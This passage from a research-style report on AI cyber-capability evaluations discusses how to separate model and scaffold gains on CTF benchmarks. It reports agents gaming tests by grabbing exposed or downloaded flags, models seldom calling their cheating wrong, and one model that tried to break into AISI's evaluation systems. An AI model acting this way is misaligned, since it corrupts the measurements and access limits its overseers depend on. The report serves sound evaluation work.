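| Standard | 483 | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) |
| Severe | 506 | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) |

The share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% to 14.7% and then 5.9%. More surprisingly, the models solved more challenges without cheating when warned. Claude Opus 4.8 captured 19 flags with no warning, eight of them without cheating. Under the standard warning it captured 20, all without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can move one model's total by about four challenges, so the rise from eight to 20 is too large to be luck.

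Deleting the cheated passes would therefore have credited Opus 4.8 with eight challenges when it could solve about 20. The same problem affects the paper's most striking figure, a fivefold inflation of GPT-5.4's score. Only two of GPT-5.4's ten passes were clean without a warning, but it had nine clean passes with the standard warning. Across all the models, cheating seems to have inflated the score by about 6 or 7 points, not the 15 that subtraction implies.

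For some challenges, inflation accounted for every solve. In the CTF-ABACUS runs, all six models recovered the flag for the Cybench challenge `robust-cbc` because the environment exposed it. Dreadnode tested five of those models and 17 others, and none captured that flag without cheating under any of the three prompts.

### Four checks

The effect on a trend depends on when each problem enters the data and which models it helps.

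| Problem | Likely misreading | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models trained on write-ups | Models improved | Too steep |
| Testers add web search partway through | Scaffolds improved | Too steep |
| Web search throughout, but newer models find more solutions | Models improved | Too steep |
| Environment exposes flags to every model | Benchmark is easy | Scores too high; too flat near the ceiling |
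| Testers remove exposed flags partway through | Models got worse | Too flat |
| Testers audit only the newer models | Progress slowed | Too flat |
| Testers score cheated passes as failures | Models that search readily lack skill | Too flat if newer models search more |

Models rarely guess a flag correctly. CAISI found that every model tried to guess flags on Cybench and none succeeded. Correct guesses would make a trend too steep if testers allowed more attempts over time.

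The best check for contamination is to run old and new models on unpublished challenges. If the newer model's lead is much smaller there than on the public benchmark, contamination may have exaggerated the trend. Both models need to attempt the same new challenges, because if only the newer model did, a lower score could reflect either less contamination or harder challenges. Live contests supply suitable challenges, but only until write-ups appear.

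Blocking the web is simple, but it also blocks legitimate uses. CAISI saw agents use the internet to install software, read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. It now allows package installation and a short list of approved sites in its cyber tests. The agent that downloaded NYU CTF Bench's own flags could still have done so with package installation allowed, so testers should also restrict which packages are available. A complete block could make scores too low, and it would flatten a trend if newer models use documentation better. A risk assessor may want a second run with open access on unpublished challenges, since real attackers can search the web but can't look up a write-up for a target that nobody has attacked.

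To seal the files, testers search the agent's environment for the flag before the test. CAISI learned to do this after agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file it had left accessible. Testers should also run the reference solution to make sure the challenge works, because agents may look for workarounds when it doesn't. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that, when given an impossible, misconfigured task, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

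Even a well-sealed test needs a review of the logs, and there is no reliable shortcut. A keyword detector in the CTF-ABACUS study matched 28.2% of exploit-backed flags and 29.0% of unsupported ones, so it did not distinguish between them. Asking the model doesn't work either, because models in AISI's tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes successful cheating. Its time-horizon trend is therefore less likely to be distorted by cheating than a chart assembled from public benchmark scores.

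When a review finds cheating, the tester should rerun the challenge for every model on the trend line, with the loophole closed and a clear rule in the prompt. If the older logs no longer exist, the tester should plot the raw scores of old and new models on one chart and the audited scores on another. Comparing raw scores from old models with audited scores from new ones would make recent progress look slower than it was.

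## Calculating the shares of model and scaffold

Even when scores are comparable and the flags have been checked, working out how much of a rise came from better models and how much from better scaffolds takes four scores, one for each pairing of the old and new model with the old and new scaffold. Even with all four, the answer depends on whether the calculation changes the model or the scaffold first. For InterCode-CTF, one of the four scores doesn't exist.

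### Which change comes first

Take the invented mixed case again, in which the score rose from 40% to 95%.

| | 2023 set-up | 2026 set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 40% | 55% |
| 2026 model | 60% | 95% |

Changing the model first adds 20 points, and then changing the set-up adds 35, so the model accounts for 20 of the 55 points, or 36%. Changing the set-up first adds 15 points, and the new model then adds 40, which makes the model's share 73%. The model's share depends on the order because the 20-point interaction is counted toward whichever change comes second.

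The Shapley average, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, takes the mean over both orders. If $S_{00}$ is the score with the old model and old set-up, $S_{10}$ the score with only the model changed, $S_{01}$ the score with only the set-up changed and $S_{11}$ the score with both changed, then

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{10} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{01})\right]$$

$$\phi_{\text{set-up}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{01} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{10})\right]$$

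The average contributions of the model and the set-up always add up to the whole rise. Here the model accounts for 30 points and the set-up for 25, so the model's share is 55%. Averaging splits the interaction equally, but this is a convention, since the data don't show that each contributed half of it. A careful report would give the range from the two orders, 36% to 73%, next to the average.

### Three scores out of four on InterCode-CTF

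Palisade's 2024 experiment provides three of the four scores for a pair of OpenAI models. The full set-up here is the version in which GPT-4o wrote its own plans.

| | Bare scaffold, 1 attempt | Full set-up, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 of 85 (30.6%) | 79 of 85 (92.9%) |
| o1-preview | 49 of 85 (57.6%) | Never run |

o1-preview was much the better model in the bare scaffold, so in the full set-up it would probably have solved at least as many tasks as GPT-4o. The missing score would then lie between 79 and 85 tasks, which is narrow enough to bound the shares.

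| | o1-preview solves 79 | o1-preview solves 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the set-up with GPT-4o | 53 tasks | 53 tasks |
| Gain from the set-up with o1-preview | 30 tasks | 36 tasks |
| Average gain from the set-up | 41.5 tasks | 44.5 tasks |
| Total rise from 26 tasks | 53 tasks | 59 tasks |
| Share due to the set-up | 78% | 75% |

The scaffold and the extra attempts together account for about 75 to 78% of the rise, and the model accounts for the rest. If o1-preview had worked poorly with the full set-up and solved only 70 tasks, the set-up's share would be 84%.

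The extra attempts explain little of this. GPT-4o solved 71 tasks with plain ReAct and one attempt. Replacing the 79 with that score, and assuming that o1-preview would have solved between 71 and 85, puts the scaffold's share at 69 to 74%.

However, the two models in this table came out about five weeks apart, and a forecaster wants to know about years of model progress. GPT-4 from June 2023 is the more relevant starting point. Turtayev and colleagues ran it only in the bare scaffold, where it solved 40 tasks, 39 fewer than GPT-4o solved in the full set-up. GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks than GPT-4 in the bare scaffold, so the model's share of the 39-task rise could be negative. The share is 32% if the full set-up would have left GPT-4 at 40 tasks, and −18% if it would have raised GPT-4 to 79 as well. The 32% figure is implausible, because GPT-4 solved 53 tasks when it had ten attempts in the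 bare scaffold. If it had also solved 53 in the full set-up, the model's share would be 15%.

### Log-odds and the ceiling

Percentage points are an awkward unit near the top of the scale, where little room is left for improvement. Log-odds avoid this limit by stretching both ends of the scale:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 95% only to 98%.

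In log-odds, bare GPT-4o scores −0.82, bare o1-preview 0.31 and GPT-4o in the full set-up 2.58. The better model adds 1.13 and the better set-up adds 3.40. If these gains are additive, so that neither depends on the other, the missing score for o1-preview in the full set-up is $2.58 + 1.13 = 3.71$, which converts to 97.6%, or 83 of the 85 tasks. The model's share of the total gain is then $1.13 / 4.52$, or about 25%, whichever change is counted first.

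The same calculation shows how a ceiling hides differences between models. An advantage of 1.13 amounts to 23 more solved tasks in the bare scaffold but only four more, or less than 5 percentage points, in the full set-up. The standard error of the difference between two such high scores on 85 tasks is about 3 points, so a single test could easily miss a gap that small. Someone who compared the two models only in the full set-up might have concluded that they were equally good.

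The model's 25% share depends on assuming additivity, which nobody can check without the missing fourth score. Log-odds also have a weakness near a perfect score. The model's share in log-odds would be 17% if o1-preview had only matched GPT-4o's 79 tasks, and 28% if it had solved 84. If it had solved all 85, the log-odds would be infinite and the share could not be calculated. One task can therefore decide whether the method works, and a benchmark on which the newest agents score 100% cannot supply the fourth score.

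### An item response model

Two-by-two tables use one total per agent. Item response theory, developed for human exams, uses the result on every task and estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied it to the public leaderboards of two coding benchmarks, treating each submitted run as a test taker. For run $a$ and task $j$, the model is

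$$\text{logit}(P_{aj}) = \mu_{m(a)} + \gamma_{s(a)} + \delta_a - b_j$$

- $P_{aj}$ is the chance that the run solves the task.
- $\mu_{m(a)}$ is the ability that the run's language model brings to any scaffold.
- $\gamma_{s(a)}$ is what its scaffold adds for any model.
- $\delta_a$ is the pair term, the part of the run's ability that its model and scaffold don't explain separately.
- $b_j$ is the difficulty of the task, part of which may come from known features such as the software project it belongs to.

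The first three terms add up to the run's ability. Each has its own variance across the leaderboard, and the model's share is

$$\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

with the other two shares calculated in the same way. Setting every $\delta_a$ to zero gives a purely additive model, so comparing how well the two versions fit the data is a test of additivity.

The two benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software issues to fix, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. The brackets give 95% intervals where Bulut reports them.

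| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds cross | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |

The first row is the least trustworthy, although it uses the most data. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold have each run only with the other, a high score could be due to either, so the split between them depends on statistical assumptions rather than evidence. The second row keeps only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. The intervals are so wide because this leaves only ten models and ten scaffolds. In this subset, removing the scaffold term didn't make the fit significantly worse.

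Terminal-Bench gives the most reliable estimate because 29 of its 55 models ran in more than one scaffold, and most runs attempted every task five times. Models' abilities, as estimated from other scaffolds, also correlated at 0.95 with their results in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold.

Model and scaffold effects are not strictly additive on either benchmark. The pair term's share is small, but its standard deviation on the crossed part of SWE-bench Verified is 0.56 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% score by about 14 points. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold built by the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38 to 39% in two others.

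Besides interaction, the pair term includes luck and any change that the labels leave out, such as a new scaffold version or more attempts. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that three submissions of the EPAM agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Bad data can also inflate the pair term. Bulut removed two runs whose files marked all or most tasks as unsolved despite reported scores of over 50%. Keeping them would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

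A different summary of the same leaderboard makes scaffolds look more important. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports an additive fit to percentage scores in which the best and worst scaffolds differ by 37.6 points and the best and worst models by 47.9. The fit explains 98.9% of the variation, but this is weak evidence for additivity because it estimates 16 quantities from 20 scores and would fit almost any data well. Each gap also depends only on its two extremes, so a single poor scaffold can widen the scaffold gap.

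### Why the coding shares don't apply to the CTFs of 2024

A variance share depends on which agents are included. On Terminal-Bench, the variance is 2.40 for models, 0.22 for scaffolds and 0.10 for model-scaffold pairs, so the model's share is 88%. If the leaderboard had included only models of similar strength, with a variance of 0.20, and nothing else had changed, the model's share would have been 38%.

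Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in their paper on harness disclosure. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and ran each in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. By their measure, the scaffold variance was 7.8 times the model variance. The ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but with gaps this small and only two runs per task, several of the reversals could be due to chance. Their result is compatible with Bulut's because they chose models that hardly differed, while Bulut's data cover models from 2023 to 2026.

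A factor's share of the spread in scores among agents also isn't its share of a rise in scores over time. If nearly every entrant to a 2026 leaderboard gives its model a full command history and room to reason, those features contribute almost nothing to the spread, but they could still have caused most of the rise when testers first added them. That is roughly what happened to GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, where the starting scaffold was much simpler than what most teams would now enter in a public contest.

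The coding data have other limits as evidence about hacking. Terminal-Bench entrants make five attempts per task and each attempt is counted separately, whereas CTF testers moved from one attempt to several and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The leaderboards are also observational. Teams choose a model and a scaffold together, and a team that can afford the strongest model may also have the best engineers, so Bulut does not treat any of the estimated effects as causal.

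### Separating model and scaffold on GAIA

Having one person run every model in every scaffold avoids the problem of teams choosing their own pairings. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The test used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, one copy of the model plans, another acts and another checks the answer. The third was a planner followed by an executor.

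Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs that a software fault cut short, all of which used Claude models.

| Model | Level 1, all three scaffolds | Level 1, the two with identical tools | Level 2, all three scaffolds | Level 2, the two with identical tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
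| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Among the three Claude models, the gap across all scaffolds is smaller for stronger models at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest, has the largest gap of any model. Starace concludes that the prediction failed and warns that the scaffold's effect may not shrink as models improve.

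The columns for identical tools weaken that conclusion. The ReAct agent had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so its low scores may reflect its tools as much as its design. Starace acknowledges this limitation and calls the comparison between the other two scaffolds the clean one. In that comparison, the Level 2 gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as predicted. Gemini is an exception, with an 11-point gap despite being a flagship model. The software fault adds more doubt, because Opus's 28-point gap halves to 14 if the runs that the fault cut short count as failures.

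A ceiling might also explain the small gaps at Level 1. The best scores there for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all lie between 83% and 85%, which suggests that these models couldn't answer the remaining questions in any of the scaffolds. Log-odds don't correct for this, because they are based on a ceiling of 100%. So only within one family and with equal tools do these results support the claim that stronger models have smaller gaps. They don't establish a rule that a forecaster could apply to GPT-4 and its successors.

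Starace's results show that scaffold effects differ between models. Allowing for an interaction between model and scaffold improved the fit far more than chance would, whichever runs Starace included. The shares therefore vary with the configurations compared. For the rise from Haiku in ReAct to Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater at Level 2, the Shapley average attributes 55% to the model. If the starting scaffold is the planner and executor instead, the model's share is 77%, with the same two models and final scaffold.

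### When a share stops meaning anything

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues ran several models in several scaffolds on a corrected version with 39 tasks. Their results include all four combinations of two of the models and two open-source scaffolds.

| | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
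|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33 of 39 (85%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 of 39 (82%) | 39 of 39 (100%) |

The two models solve the same number of tasks in OpenCode but differ by 19 in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode, but that probably explains little of the discrepancy, since the same change in a third scaffold let it solve only one more task.

Suppose a trend line went from GPT-5.4 in OpenCode to Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, a rise of six tasks. The Shapley average assigns nine tasks to the model and minus three to the scaffold, or 150% and −50%. These shares are calculated correctly, but they wouldn't help anyone forecast the next model's score or choose a scaffold. When changing the scaffold helps one model and hurts the other, the four scores for each model in each scaffold are more informative than any share.

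Equal totals can also hide large differences. Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with OpenCode and 32 with CORE-Agent, but with each scaffold it solved six tasks that it failed with the other. Some of that may be run-to-run luck, but the causes of failure also differed. Across all the models, agents using OpenCode mostly failed because they ran out of time or couldn't install the software they needed, while those using CORE-Agent more often calculated the wrong quantity. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that model and scaffold effects are "not cleanly separable".

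How well model and scaffold gains can be separated seems to depend on which models and scaffolds are compared. Treating the gains as additive is a fair approximation across many models of very different strength in reasonably complete scaffolds. It fails when a model does badly in a scaffold for reasons specific to that pairing, as GPT-5.4 did in CORE-Agent. GPT-4o's bare InterCode-CTF score, well below that of the older GPT-4, looks like another such case. If so, every share calculated from those 26 tasks exaggerates how much a better scaffold would have helped a typical model.

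### Existing CTF grids

No published experiment appears to have run both old and new models in both old and new scaffolds on the same CTF challenges. Some studies have run each of several models in more than one scaffold on hacking tasks. For example, the Cybench team compared two models in four scaffolds, and Lee and colleagues tested three models in two. These studies used models of similar age, so they can't show how much years of model progress contributed.

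*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an international joint test that used a similar method. Besides the token limit, the testers varied the prompt, tools and temperature for Models E and F, usually one at a time. Their InterCode-CTF results for three prompts form a small grid.

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
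| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 points |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 points |
| Adds a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 points |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt, and neither elaborate prompt helped. But a new prompt is a much smaller change than a new scaffold. When the testers removed the command-line or Python tool, the agents often ran the missing tool through the remaining one, so even this change was smaller than it looks. Seah and colleagues also had no older model for comparison.

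### A crossed CTF experiment

The following design would fill the gap.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Models | Four, one from each year from 2023 to 2026, with exact versions recorded |
| Scaffolds | Three: the bare 2023 InterCode design, a 2024 design with ReAct and planning, and a current agent |
| Tasks | 100 unpublished challenges, ranging from minutes to a full day of expert work |
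| Attempts | Five independent runs of every task in every pairing |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run, with tokens, turns and cost logged throughout |
| Scoring | All captured flags, and separately those that an audit of the logs confirms |

This comes to 6,000 runs. At about $10 each, the average for AISI's long runs, they would cost about $60,000, not including the work of writing the challenges.

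The tasks must be unpublished, to rule out contamination, and must cover a wide range of difficulty. If the best model-scaffold pairing solves every task or the worst solves none, the ceiling or floor will distort the shares, as it did on InterCode-CTF. A short pilot with those two pairings would show whether the range is wide enough.

Adding tasks can't make up for having too few scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks. They measured how reliably a test ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

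$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. The test has $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces every source of error except $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is half of $\sigma_M^2$, the test's reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with one scaffold or 0.86 with three, however many tasks it has. On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

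The scaffolds also need to differ in more than one feature, since a design that works well on one kind of task can do badly on another. ReAct gave GPT-4o its largest gain on InterCode-CTF, but *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found it was the worst scaffold on customer-service tasks for all three models tested, including GPT-4o, though with only 15 tasks per pairing of model and scaffold.

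Every scaffold should have the same programs installed and the same web access, to avoid the problem with tools in the GAIA study. The same model should do all the planning and acting within a run. Testers should also freeze the scaffold versions, because a month-long test could otherwise end with a different scaffold from the one it started with. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites a count of 185 settings in the documentation for Claude Code, and between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five scaffolds.

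To give older models a fair test, each scaffold should shorten the history to fit the model's context window and accept commands in the format the model handles best. Testers should report how often commands still failed to parse.

Running each task five times gives both a single-attempt and a five-attempt score, so the number of attempts can be a third factor alongside model and scaffold. The Shapley average would then be taken over six possible orders using eight scores, with no further testing needed. The log-tracing method from *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* would show whether the shares change when only earned flags count.

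Repeated runs also help the tester distinguish a true interaction from luck, which Bulut could do only in part. With 100 tasks and five runs each, run-to-run variation gives the interaction in any two-by-two part of the grid a standard error of at most 4.5 points. An interaction of 20 points, as in the invented mixed case, would be clear, but one of 5 points could be luck. The tester should publish every score in the grid and every run's result, so that readers who prefer a different order or scale can recalculate the shares.

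The 2023 model is the hardest component to obtain. OpenAI's shutdown date for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has passed, so an open-weight model from that year would probably have to replace it. The result would then apply to GPT-4 only by analogy. A smaller version of the experiment, with GPT-4o as the old model, would need two models, two scaffolds and 2,000 runs, and would cost about $20,000. It would have to finish before OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o in January 2027.
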